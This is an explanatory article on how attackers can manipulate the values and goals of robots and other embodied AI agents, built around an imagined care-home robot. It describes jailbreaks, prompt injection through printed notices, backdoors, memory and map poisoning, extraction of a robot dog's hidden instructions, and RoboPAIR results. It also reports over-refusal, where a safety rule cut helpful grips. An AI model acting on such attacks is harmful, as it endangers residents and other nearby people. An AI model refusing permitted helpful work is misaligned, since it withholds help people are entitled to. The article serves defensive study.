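# Protecting Robots and Other Embodied AI Agents from Manipulation of Their Values

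## How an embodied AI agent gets its goals

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a body or vehicle, such as a robot, drone or self-driving car. Early industrial robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed for a single task. Since the early 2020s, developers have increasingly handed decisions to large AI models trained on text, images and recordings of robots at work. So a person can now ask for something in ordinary words, and the machine works out the steps.

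That openness is also a weakness, because a robot that takes spoken requests, reads signs and keeps a record of past conversations has many inputs that can alter what it does. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, that an attacker may be able to make the robot itself produce harmful behaviour by changing information that the model trusts, without ever touching a motor controller.

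An agent's values, such as "do not hurt anyone", are the lasting standards it uses to rank outcomes and refuse actions. Its goal, such as "get the glasses to Room 4", is what it is trying to bring about at the moment. The values should hold through thousands of goals.

Our running example is an imagined robot that works in a care home. It has wheels, one arm, cameras, a microphone and a map of the building. It can go to a room, pick up an object and hand it over. A language model, an AI model that reads and writes text and in this case also takes in images, chooses which of these skills to use next. The home's managers have given the robot standing rules, including one to hand medicine only to nurses. Robots roughly like this exist. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Google model calls the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a robot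 made by Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack on request.

### One request through the loop

A resident in Room 4 asks the robot to bring her glasses from the lounge. Speech recognition turns her request into text, which the language model receives as its instruction. The model also receives information from the software around it, which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) calls the "harness". The harness gathers what the model needs for a decision: facts about the surroundings, the user and the robot's own body. Here it adds the current camera images, a note from memory that her glasses have a red frame, and the position of the arm.

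The agent uses this material to update its world model, the stored description of its surroundings. The world model now consists of the map, a mark for a red pair of glasses on the lounge table, when a camera last recorded them, and where people are sitting. The language model then writes a plan to go to the lounge, pick up the glasses, go to Room 4, and hand them over. Each step becomes a call to a skill, and ordinary control software turns the call into wheel speeds and joint angles. After the glasses move, the cameras record the change in the lounge, and the loop starts again.

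Liu and colleagues write the same loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, m is memory and anything the agent has looked up, and o is the raw observation. These feed the world model s, the model's internal reasoning h, the plan p and the executable action a. After the action, r is the state of the robot and x is the state of its physical surroundings. The subscript t counts passes through the loop. Because the next observation comes from the changed surroundings, a mistake on one pass becomes part of the input to the next. For example, if the arm nudges the glasses off the table, the robot has to look for them on the floor. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that small errors can grow in this way into large physical deviations even when no single component fails outright.

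The agent also has to judge when it has finished, which is harder for a robot than for a chatbot. Grid Robotics breaks this judgement into four questions: whether the skill accepted the call, whether it stopped running, whether the intended physical effect occurred, and whether that effect satisfies what the person wanted. An arm can report a completed grasp while the glasses are still on the table, so the fact that a skill has stopped running is poor evidence that it had the intended effect.

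The parts of the loop run at very different speeds. Grid Robotics puts motor control at roughly 50 to 1,000 updates a second, whereas a large general-purpose model may take several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision. A resident can step into the corridor while the model is still deciding. The control software therefore has to keep the robot steady and within its limits without waiting for the language model, so some of the robot's actions never pass through the component that reads the rules.

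### Two designs, and where a plan is readable

The care-home robot follows the older of the two main designs. Its language model is the planner, which turns a request into a sequence of actions, and its conventional control software is the executor, which carries out those actions with motors and brakes. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) adds a translation step between the two, which converts the planner's text into function calls or code that the hardware can run. This design helps anyone protecting the robot because the plan exists as text or code before anything moves, so a person or a second program can check it and flag problems.

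The other design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind VLA that can control a whole humanoid, including its fingers, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor in November. A VLA need not produce any text between receiving images and moving the robot. Figure AI's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1 each have an upper and a lower part, but Grid Robotics notes that the upper part passes down only a latent representation, a set of numbers with no agreed interpretation. An inspector who intercepted it would not learn what the robot was about to do. The VLA π0.5 is easier to inspect because it first writes out a subtask and then generates the movements for it.

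Developers often combine the designs. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team use one model as the planner and give it a VLA as a tool. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the VLA an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The VLA splits this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It can also write a line of text for each small motion of the gripper, so there is readable text at every level.

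That text is not always reliable. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes written reasoning that improves a robot's performance from written reasoning that reflects how the model arrived at its movement. A VLA's commentary can agree with what the arm does and still contain statements with little basis in the camera image. A plan handed to an executor is more reliable, because the executor runs only that plan. The planner's reasons may be wrong, but the steps it lists are the ones the executor carries out. A reader still has to check the details of those steps, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model can give a harmless explanation while the coordinates, speed or target object in the function call have already changed.

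In 2026 the boundary between the designs became harder to draw. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, can issue numerical arm commands itself. The Galbot Team tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten two-armed tasks, many of them long or delicate, Astra's own commands succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts. When Astra instead reviewed movements proposed by π0.5, correcting some and passing the rest, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50, and about 86% of the executed steps were π0.5's. On a set of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks, Astra did better alone, succeeding in 49 of 50 attempts compared with 46 for the pair. So the same model may write a plan at one moment and send raw arm positions at the next. An assessor therefore has to check for a readable plan on each route by which commands reach the motors, not just for the robot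 as a whole.

### Where values and goals sit

No single component contains "the robot's values". In the care-home robot at least six places affect what it pursues or refuses.

| Place | What it holds | In the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring function | A formula that ranks options by number | A penalty for driving close to people |
| Trained weights | Tendencies to comply or refuse, learned in training | The language model's tendency to refuse to hurt someone |
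| Standing instructions | Written rules that accompany every request | "Hand medicine only to nurses" |
| User's request | The current goal | Glasses to Room 4 |
| Memory | Preferences, past events, saved plans | Her glasses have a red frame |
| World model | What the agent treats as true of its surroundings | Glasses on the lounge table, two people in the dining room |

The scoring function is the easiest to inspect. Suppose the robot scores each route by adding its length in metres to a penalty, w, for each person it will pass within one metre, and takes the route with the lowest score. The way back through the dining room is 20 metres long and passes two people. The corridor is 30 metres long and empty. With w set to 10, the dining room scores 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 and the corridor scores 30, so the robot takes the corridor. The penalty w is a small part of the robot's values, and an engineer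 can read it directly.

A model's trained weights are millions or billions of numbers set during training, and none is labelled with a value such as "do not hurt people". Developers can only infer the model's values from its behaviour. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) cites a test called RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful robot-arm trials and refused two. In the other 38, it neither completed the task nor refused it, so a low rate of harm in such a test could be due more to a clumsy arm than to good values.

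Standing instructions are in plain language, and some developers expand them into a constitution, a written set of rules for the model's conduct. Ma and colleagues trace many attacks to the lack of strict isolation between safety rules and text from users or the environment. The rule about medicine and a stranger's remark in the corridor both reach the language model as words, and the model has to determine which one has authority.

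Memory and the world model store information, but they also affect what the agent does. A saved preference works as an instruction every time the agent retrieves it. Liu and colleagues compare a corrupted memory to a lasting break-in, since brief access on one day can influence many later tasks. The world model determines which action the agent's standards favour, although it contains no standards itself.

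### Four kinds of interference

The route calculation shows how attacks differ in kind. An attacker who lowers w from 10 to 2 has changed the robot's values. The dining room route now totals 24, less than the corridor's 30, so the robot drives past two frail people at close range on this errand and every later one. Retraining the model or rewriting the standing rules would also have a lasting effect. Such changes can also be subtle. Ma and colleagues describe attacks that leave the explicit prohibitions alone and shift the trade-offs between competing aims.

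Changing the robot's current goal does not change w. Suppose a visitor persuades the robot to collect a bottle of pills for a resident instead of the glasses. The rule about medicine is still in place and may stop the errand, so robust values offer some protection against a hijacked goal.

They offer much less protection against false beliefs. Suppose someone alters the world model so that the dining room appears empty. With w still at 10, that route now has a cost of 20 and the corridor a cost of 30, so the robot drives through the dining room because it is applying its values to a false map. Its cameras may catch the error on the way, if the software compares their images with the map. Liu and colleagues separate the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions because a planner can follow the user's request faithfully and still derive a harmful plan. Filters that look for malicious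 wording will find little, since every sentence in the exchange is harmless in itself.

Finally, an attacker can bypass the AI and drive the motors. Someone who gains access to the robot's internal network may send wheel commands directly, so the robot never computes a route cost and the language model never receives a request it could refuse. An attacker with direct access to the controls can also freeze the robot at a bad moment, such as when it is blocking a fire exit.

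All four can end in the same collision, but they need different fixes. For example, better training would not correct a forged map, and someone with a stolen network password could still get in even if the map were perfect. Liu and colleagues divide the points of entry more finely, into twelve attack surfaces.

### Names for attacks, and the difference between security and safety

Three terms for attacks recur throughout the field. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text or speech from an unauthorised source that the model treats as a command, such as a printed notice that sends the robot to another room. A backdoor is behaviour that someone hid in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

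These terms describe techniques, and they do not correspond one-to-one with the four kinds of interference. A backdoor in the care-home robot could make it refuse fewer requests, or it could leave its refusals unchanged and make its arm drift whenever a certain object is in view.

A jailbreak must also pass through more stages to succeed in a robot than in a chatbot. Liu and colleagues list three conditions for success: the model accepts the request, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the executor can carry out the plan. Huang and colleagues report that jailbreaks designed for chatbots often fail at the later stages, because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that the robot does not have. Counting the requests that the model failed to refuse therefore overstates the physical danger. This protection may not last, since a planner that writes better plans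 for honest users will presumably write better ones for attackers.

Liu and colleagues define security as protection against people who intend to do damage. Safety also covers accidents, such as a perception error, a bad plan or a slippery floor. If the robot runs into a walking frame because glare kept it from seeing the frame, that is a safety failure. The same collision is the result of an attack if someone stuck a pattern on the frame to confuse the camera. The difference matters most when someone offers test results as proof. A thousand uneventful deliveries are decent evidence that the robot can handle glare, which occurs at random, but they provide very little evidence that it can withstand an adversary, who will look for an arrangement those deliveries never included.

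## Estimate the harm a manipulated agent could do

An estimate of harm depends on how likely someone is to take over the agent's values or goals and how much damage the agent could then do. The likelihood is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues warn that their count of published attacks reflects where researchers have looked and doesn't show how often attacks happen in use. The damage is easier to estimate, because an assessor can find out how fast a robot drives, what its arm can lift and who lives in the building. It therefore makes sense to assume that an attack has succeeded and work out what the agent could do before someone stopped it.

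### A robot and a chatbot

When an attacker gets a chatbot to produce something harmful, the result is text, and a person still has to act on it. Liu and colleagues point out that the same manipulation of a robot can cause a collision, a dropped object or unsafe contact, and some of that damage is irreversible. There is also less time to step in. If the care-home robot can drive at 1 metre per second, it can travel five metres while its language model spends five seconds on a decision, so a safety check that waits for the model may come too late.

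In some ways, a manipulated robot is less dangerous than a manipulated chatbot. A chatbot can give the same bad advice to a million people in a day, whereas one robot can only hit people near it or drop things on them. Some attacks are also harder to carry out in the physical world. Liu and colleagues note that an attack through a robot's cameras has to work despite changes in distance, lighting and viewing angle.

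### A robot that predicts what people want

To help someone, a robot often has to predict what they will do and judge which outcome is good for them. An attacker could use the same predictions to hurt that person. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) tested how small a change to the software would turn a helpful robot into a harmful one.

The experiment used two Naos, humanoid robots 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, and only one was correct in each trial. A red Nao played the part of a human, and a blue Nao was its assistant. Only the assistant had information about which button was correct. The red Nao set off towards one of them.

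The assistant ran an "ethical layer", extra software on top of its ordinary controller, about once a second. Each time, the layer considered five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It then predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the player was heading for the button closest to its direction of travel and would switch to any button the assistant pointed at. It also assumed that the robots' obstacle avoidance would stop them both if they came within half a metre of each other.

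Finally, the layer gave each robot's predicted position a score:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button, in metres. A robot that ends up on the wrong button (d = 0) scores 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. At 1 metre, the score is 1/(1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999. The score passes 0.5 at 0.25 metres, so in practice the formula separates being on the wrong button from being nearly anywhere else. The layer carried out the action with the highest total score if the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

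What made the assistant helpful was the choice of whose score to use as the total. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions, changing a single line of code each time:

| Total score | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's score (helpful) | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button, and the player switches |
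| The assistant's own score (competitive) | Assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant walks to the correct button, and the player carries on to the wrong one |
| The negative of the player's score (aggressive) | Assistant points to the wrong button, and the player switches | Assistant does nothing |

When a player is heading for the correct button and the buttons are 1 metre apart, the helpful version of the assistant scores 0.999 for doing nothing and 0.08 for pointing to the wrong button, so it does nothing. Putting a minus sign in front changes those scores to −0.999 and −0.08, which makes pointing to the wrong button the better option. Both versions use the same code to predict the player's movements.

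The published traces show only three runs for each of the six combinations in the table, but the behaviour follows from the formula, so more runs would mostly confirm that the Nao robots can carry it out. A more serious limitation is that the "human" was a robot programmed to obey the pointing, so the experiment provides no evidence about how easily a robot can mislead a real person.

A robot that adapts to its user could plausibly manipulate that user fairly well. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that a robot gains influence as it becomes more personally relevant to someone, and that manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. A rehabilitation robot, for example, might keep choosing exercises that the patient finds comfortable and leave out harder ones that the patient needs. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the ability to model other minds as "dual-use"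 in a sense, because an AI system could use it to respect people's preferences or to manipulate them.

### Does "easy to invert" mean "more dangerous"?

Alan Winfield has argued both sides of this question. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that there might be no choice but to make driverless cars ethical. To guard against hacking, he proposed having a secure server authenticate the robot's ethical rules. By February 2018 he was "not so sure". In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he expressed very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, and gave driverless cars as an example of where not to do it.

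*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the conference version of the paper, reports the same three experiments as the 2016 version but draws a harsher conclusion. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield already doubted that authentication would deter determined hackers, and looked to regulation and legislation instead. In 2018, they still called for governance, but concluded that even with strong ethical governance, the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics was high enough to raise serious doubts about building ethical robots for safety-critical work.

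They argue that explicit ethics make a robot especially dangerous because a small number of rules control its behaviour. An attacker who changes those rules gets a robot that is already good at predicting people. Turning a robot without explicit ethics into a weapon would take much more work. Winfield repeats the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies by eight researchers and commentators, where he calls the ethical code "a single point of vulnerability".

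It helps to write down what would have to be true. Let p be the chance that an attacker takes control of the robot in a given year, and H the damage that would follow. Use the subscript 1 for a robot with ethical reasoning and 0 for the same robot without it. Let B be the harm that ethical reasoning prevents in ordinary use. Then the ethical robot is more dangerous overall only if

p₁H₁ − p₀H₀ > B

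The Nao experiment measured none of these quantities. A one-line change is a small edit for someone who can already alter the code, but getting that access may be hard, and anyone who has it can probably change other lines too. Some invented numbers show how much the extra risk depends on access. Suppose p is 1% for both robots, and a successful attack causes 100 injuries without ethical reasoning and 150 with it. The extra risk is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 injuries a year, which the benefits of a useful ethical layer might easily outweigh. If concentrating the rules also raises p₁ to 3%, the extra risk is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 injuries a year, which makes the ethical layer much harder to justify.

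Ordinary software also contains terms that an attacker could reverse, so the claim that explicit ethics make robots uniquely vulnerable looks too strong. The care-home robot's route planner does no ethical reasoning, but if its penalty for passing close to a person were changed from 10 to −10, a 35-metre detour past four people would score 35 − 40 = −5. The robot would prefer that detour to the empty 30-metre corridor, because −5 is lower than the corridor's score of 30. Any robot that avoids people must be able to detect them, and an attacker who wanted the robot to find people would need little more than that ability.

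An agent whose values have been completely reversed may still be able to do little harm. The aggressive Nao could still only walk, point or wait, and its obstacle avoidance was separate from the line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield changed. The worst it did was make the other robot lose a game.

Machine ethicists, who study how to build ethical behaviour into machines, have replied to the argument in several ways. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that if the technique that lets a machine reason ethically is also easy to corrupt, that would weigh heavily against the reasons for building it. But they point out that machines without ethical reasoning can be corrupted too, so leaving it out doesn't solve the problem, and that adding it might make some systems more resilient. They also warn that a corrupted machine that is good at explaining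 its decisions could persuade people to accept bad ones, a danger the Naos did not pose.

In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Erica Neely observes that people can misuse almost any object, yet we don't require all objects to be light because someone could drop a heavy one out of a window. Alejandro Rosas worries more about a robot that can move freely and learn any kind of fact but has no moral rules. Adam Poulsen would let robots make some ethical choices but give safe design priority over them. In his example, an electric wheelchair lets an impatient user take the controls, but locks the user out when the chair is about to hit someone. Poulsen's approach seems the most useful for an engineer, because the safety lockout still works after someone has corrupted the part that makes ethical choices, as long as the attacker can't reach both.

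Researchers agree less about the size of B. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think safe robots are enough. A heart monitor on an intensive care ward is used in an ethically serious setting, but it doesn't need to reflect on ethics. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that a merely safe robot might not push you into a river, but it wouldn't try to rescue you either. A care robot that considered only safety might also insist that a patient take medicine they have chosen to refuse. Formosa and Ryan do not discuss hacking, so their argument addresses the size of B but not p or H.

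Concentrated rules also have an advantage, because someone can check them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Winfield, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher proved that their agent never carries out a plan it has classed as unethical when it has an ethical one available. If every option breaks a rule, it takes the least unethical one. The proof applies only to the code as written, so it would not cover edited rules. It also covers only what the agent has worked out about its plans, so it gives no protection against a false map.

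West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a similar argument about language models. They argue that training a model to behave well sharpens its distinction between good and bad, which may make it easier for an adversary to reverse the model's behaviour along that dimension while leaving its other abilities intact. Their article is an opinion piece, but it cites theoretical and empirical work on jailbreaks in support. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes between failing to prevent misuse and making it easier. Current training methods fail to prevent misuse, and a small amount of further training can override them, but it doesn't follow that they make misuse easier. To show that, someone would have to attack two models that differ only in this training and find that the better-behaved one does more damage afterwards.

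### A language-planned robot and a fixed-program machine

A cash machine makes no difficult ethical decisions. Cave and colleagues explain that it is safe because people have placed limits on it, requiring a valid card and PIN and capping how much money it dispenses. Their other example is an automated factory where the one moral requirement is that all machines shut down when a person walks in. Recognising a person may be technically difficult, but once the system has done so, it can shut the machines down without weighing any other considerations.

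Someone who takes over a fixed-program machine has to supply the new behaviour, perhaps by writing new movements for an industrial arm. A language-planned robot can work out many of the steps itself, so more people could misuse it, and for more purposes. But this ability does not make the robot any stronger, and a large industrial arm with a simple program could still do far more damage in a single blow than the care-home robot.

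Factories can keep people away from such arms. Formosa and Ryan discuss a general version of this approach, which Robbins calls "envelopment": a dishwasher is safer than a humanoid robot washing dishes because it does the whole job inside a box. A care robot has to work next to people, so its designers can enclose very little of what it does.

The flexibility of language models also extends to planning how a robot applies force. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three models from early 2025 to plan forces for a robot to apply to a person's body. Half of the six tasks were helpful, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and half would injure the same parts of the body. They ran 1,800 queries, some with an added safety rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. The rule reduced how often the models supplied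 a substantial force from 53% to 19% for the harmful tasks, and from 50% to 38% for the helpful ones. No robot carried out the plans, so the study did not measure how many would have worked.

The main safeguard against the danger of capable models is their ability to recognise and refuse a harmful request, which a fixed-program machine lacks. In these results, recognition did not always lead to refusal. With the rule in place, the models flagged harm in 71% of the harmful requests, but one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, often flagged the harm and then supplied a force anyway. Newer models are not necessarily better at refusing, since GPT-6 Astra refused only two of the 100 harmful trials in RoboHarm.

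Refusal can also make a robot less useful. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues had the models choose how hard a robot should grip a wrist or neck. The safety rule reduced harmful grips from 67% to 1.7%, but it also reduced helpful ones from 91% to 45%. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving helpful grips altogether, whereas GPT-4.1 Mini still gave all of them and almost no harmful ones. The loss of usefulness therefore isn't inevitable, and a buyer comparing models should measure it.

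Refusal also does nothing against attacks that bypass the language model.

### What limits the damage

H depends more on the machine and its surroundings than on how clever the planner is. The table lists the main limits, with invented values for the care-home robot.

| Limit | What it determines | Care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which people and objects the robot can get to | Every resident's room, and the medicine trolley |
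| Force | How hard it can push, grip or strike | Weighs 60 kg; the arm lifts 2 kg |
| Speed | Impact energy, and time to get out of the way | Up to 1 metre per second |
| Skills | What it can do without new software | Go to a room, pick up an object, hand it over |
| Nearby people | How many it could hurt, and how badly | 30 residents, many unsteady on their feet |
| Linked units | How far one attack could spread | 200 robots share an update service |
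| Reversibility | Whether anyone can put things right | Staff can find lost glasses but can't undo a broken hip |

These limits interact. Impact energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so the 60 kg robot carries 30 joules at 1 metre per second. Halving its speed cuts that to 7.5 joules and gives a resident twice as long to move. But 7.5 joules may still be enough to make a frail person fall, so an assessor can't judge a speed limit without considering who is nearby.

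A small fault can become a large one when many units are linked. Cave and colleagues argue that minor mistakes we would accept from one driver may become very serious when every driverless car from a large manufacturer makes them. In the care-home case, a flaw in the shared software could put all 200 robots at risk.

### An estimate for the care-home robot

We consider four things a manipulated robot could do. The first is to drive into residents. They would most likely be injured by falling, and the robot could knock down several before someone pressed the stop button. An independent bumper switch that cuts the motors would reduce the harm, even if an attacker had reversed the robot's values.

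The robot could also hand out the wrong medicine. This takes almost no force, but it may be the worst of the four harms, because a resident who is used to the robot bringing the right things might swallow the pills without asking. If each delivery takes six minutes and nobody notices for an hour, one robot could make ten wrong deliveries, or 2,000 could be made if the same attack reaches all 200 robots. If only a nurse can unlock the trolley, the robot can't take pills from it, and the estimate falls to nearly zero.

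Third, the robot could stop in front of a fire exit. On most days this would be a nuisance, but during a fire it could kill people. The estimate depends on how quickly staff could push the 60 kg robot out of the way, and on whether its wheels lock when the power is off.

Finally, the robot could cause harm by doing nothing. The aggressive Nao did this whenever the player was already making a mistake. Inaction can do more harm as the robot becomes more useful. If staff rely on it to bring a resident's walking frame, for example, an attacker could cause a fall by making it stay where it is.

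Now suppose the home is considering a more capable language model that also remembers each resident's habits. The collision estimate hardly changes, since the robot is no heavier or faster. The medicine estimate could rise or fall. The new model might refuse a visitor's request to give pills to a resident when the old one would have complied. But if an attacker altered the world model so that it listed a resident as a nurse, the new model might follow its rule and hand over the pills. Its memory might also show which residents take whatever they are given. This matters much less if the trolley is locked, so the home should fit the lock before it upgrades the model.

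## List who can change the agent's goals

Once the care home has estimated what a manipulated robot could do, it needs to know who could manipulate it. Security engineers record this in a threat model, a list of who might interfere with a system, what each of them can reach, and what they could change from there. For a robot, it helps to add the first trust boundary each would cross. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system with more power to act. For example, a spoken sentence crosses one when it becomes an instruction to the language model, and a line of the plan crosses another when it becomes a movement of the arm.

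### Six parties and four levels of access

Ordinary users, who in the care home are residents, nurses and most visitors, can ask the robot for things. The owner, represented here by the home's managers, can also write the standing rules. A bystander makes no requests but can talk near the robot or leave things where its cameras will record them. A supplier provides a model, training data or software updates. A network intruder gets into the home's Wi-Fi or the cloud service behind the robot. Another robot also belongs on the list, because someone may have taken it over and this robot may believe its messages.

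Some of these parties need very little skill to change the agent's goals. In tests of language models for robots, every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm (Lindahl, 2025, Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute).

Researchers sort attackers by how much of the system they can see or touch. Liu and colleagues use four levels:

- **Black-box access** means that the attacker can give the robot inputs and watch what it does, but can't see inside. Talking to it counts, and so does moving objects around it.
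- **Gray-box access** adds partial knowledge, such as which skills the robot has or how its software fits together.
- **White-box access** covers the model's weights, its training data or its internal calculations.
- **System-level access** reaches the machinery around the model, including network links, passwords, cloud services and messages between robots.

These levels of access can't be ranked in a single order. Someone with system-level access may be able to control the robot's wheels while knowing nothing about its language model. Physical closeness is a separate factor, because a printed notice can influence the robot only if someone can get it into the building.

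An attacker's level of access can also rise during an attack. In a talk published by CCC, a German association of hackers, researchers describe how one sentence to the language model in a Unitree humanoid led to full control of the robot's computer. So a threat model that assumes visitors have black-box access should also record what further access they could gain by using it.

### The first boundary an attack crosses

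Suppose the home hasn't yet fitted a lock to the medicine trolley, and the robot delivers pills to a resident in Room 4 who should not have them. A visitor may have asked for the delivery. Someone may have left a notice on the trolley that the robot took as a command, or added a false note about the resident's prescriptions to the robot's memory. An intruder on the network could have changed the room number after the language model wrote a correct plan. Each of these routes needs its own fix, as do the four kinds of interference.

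For this reason, Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises. They call that boundary the attack surface, and they describe an attack with four terms:

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the first boundary, M is the technique, P is the path through the rest of the system, and E is the final effect. For the notice on the trolley, B₀ is the readable surroundings and M is prompt injection. P runs through the plan and then the function call, and E is the wrong delivery.

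The rule separates attacks that look alike. If the cameras read a notice correctly and the model obeys it, the mistake is giving those words any authority. If a printed pattern makes the vision software miss a walking frame, the mistake is in perception. Better cameras might help with the pattern, but they would only make the notice easier to read. A backdoor from a supplier counts as a training-stage attack even if an object in the lounge sets it off a year later.

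The first boundary is harder to find in a VLA because its stages are not separate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels depend on judgement, especially for these systems. An assessor who can't decide between two boundaries should probably list both, since the purpose is to find places that need protection.

### What researchers have studied

Liu and colleagues applied this scheme to 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, which they collected up to August 15, 2026. Of the 58 attacks, 30 date from 2026. The table shows how many records cover each of the twelve surfaces, which fall into five layers. The examples are from the imagined care home.

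| Layer | Surface | Example | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply | Models, data and suppliers | An update contains a model with a backdoor | 16 | 12 |
| Incoming information | User instructions | A visitor asks for pills | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | A stored note gives the wrong prescription | 2 | 2 |
| | Readable surroundings | A notice tells the robot to leave the lounge | 10 | 5 |
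| | Cameras and other sensors | A pattern hides a walking frame | 29 | 20 |
| | World state | The map shows an empty dining room | 4 | 8 |
| Reasoning and decisions | Internal reasoning | A tampered reasoning step treats a visitor as a nurse | 12 | 10 |
| | Plans and goals | Someone swaps the destination in the plan | 17 | 22 |
| | Action commands and skills | A function call contains the wrong speed | 29 | 46 |
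| Infrastructure and collaboration | Networks and cloud services | An intruder forges a message to the wheels | 6 | 2 |
| | Other robots | Another robot falsely reports a clear corridor | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution | Motor control and availability | Someone freezes the robot at a fire exit | 5 | 18 |

One record can count under several surfaces, so the attack column adds up to 149. The counts also include surfaces that an attack reached later. For example, an attack that starts with a user's request also counts under action commands if it ends in a harmful function call, so the 29 records for action commands may include attacks that began elsewhere.

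Defences cluster close to the motors. About three-quarters of the records cover action commands, and motor control has 18 defence records and five attack records. Liu and colleagues attribute this to engineers' preference for putting a last check between the physical world and a model they can't fully trust. Such a check can stop the arm from swinging at someone, whatever caused the swing. But a monitor that checks only movement can't detect the robot handing a resident the wrong pills, because the robot moves exactly as it would when delivering the right ones.

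Context and memory is the most neglected surface, with two records of attacks and two of defences. Networks and cloud services have only two defences for six attacks, and trust between robots has four of each. The world state has twice as many defences as attacks, but it is less protected than that ratio suggests. Many of those defences use the robot's map to judge whether an action is safe, and researchers have done much less work on how someone could falsify the map.

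The attack column shows what researchers have studied most, not which attacks are most dangerous. Many papers study attacks on images and movements because VLA research is popular and, as Liu and colleagues point out, these attacks are relatively easy to score. They also left out much conventional robot security to keep the survey focused on AI models, which lowers the count for networks. Yet some of the best evidence of a weakness in robots on the market concerns wireless networking. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models that gives an attacker complete control and could spread from robot to robot.

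The counts also don't measure how many robots expose a given surface or how much harm an attack on it causes. If the care-home robot saves a note after every conversation, any visitor who talks to it can write to its memory, and the home should worry about that surface even if few papers study it.

### The user's own channel

A robot has to accept requests from its users, so the home can't close this channel. The best-known test of it is now mostly of historical interest. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, an attack that uses language models to automatically reword a harmful request so that the robot's model accepts it and produces something the robot can run.

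They tried it on three systems, each with a different level of access. Dolphins is an Nvidia language model for driving, and its weights are public. The Jackal is a small wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics. They controlled it through a GPT-4o planner, and the attacker knew the planner's instructions and structure. The Unitree Go2 is a commercial robot dog that they could reach only by voice, and its language model appeared to be GPT-3.5. For each system they chose seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and attempted each task five times.

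| System | Access | What counted as success | Direct request | Older chatbot attack | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | White-box | The model wrote a dangerous driving plan | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | Gray-box | The robot took actions that served the request | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | Black-box | The robot physically did what the attacker asked | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

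The three perfect scores measure different things. In the Dolphins test, the model only had to write a plan for a short video clip, and no car moved. The Go2 result is the most worrying because the attack needed the least access and made a real robot move.

The access labels can be misleading. Dolphins' public weights gave RoboPAIR no special advantage, because RoboPAIR works by exchanging text with a model. The Go2 was less of a black box than its label suggests, because Robey and colleagues first got it to disclose its hidden standing instructions, including a list of its functions. A secret prompt is therefore weak protection, and the home should assume that a patient visitor can find out the robot's rules and skills.

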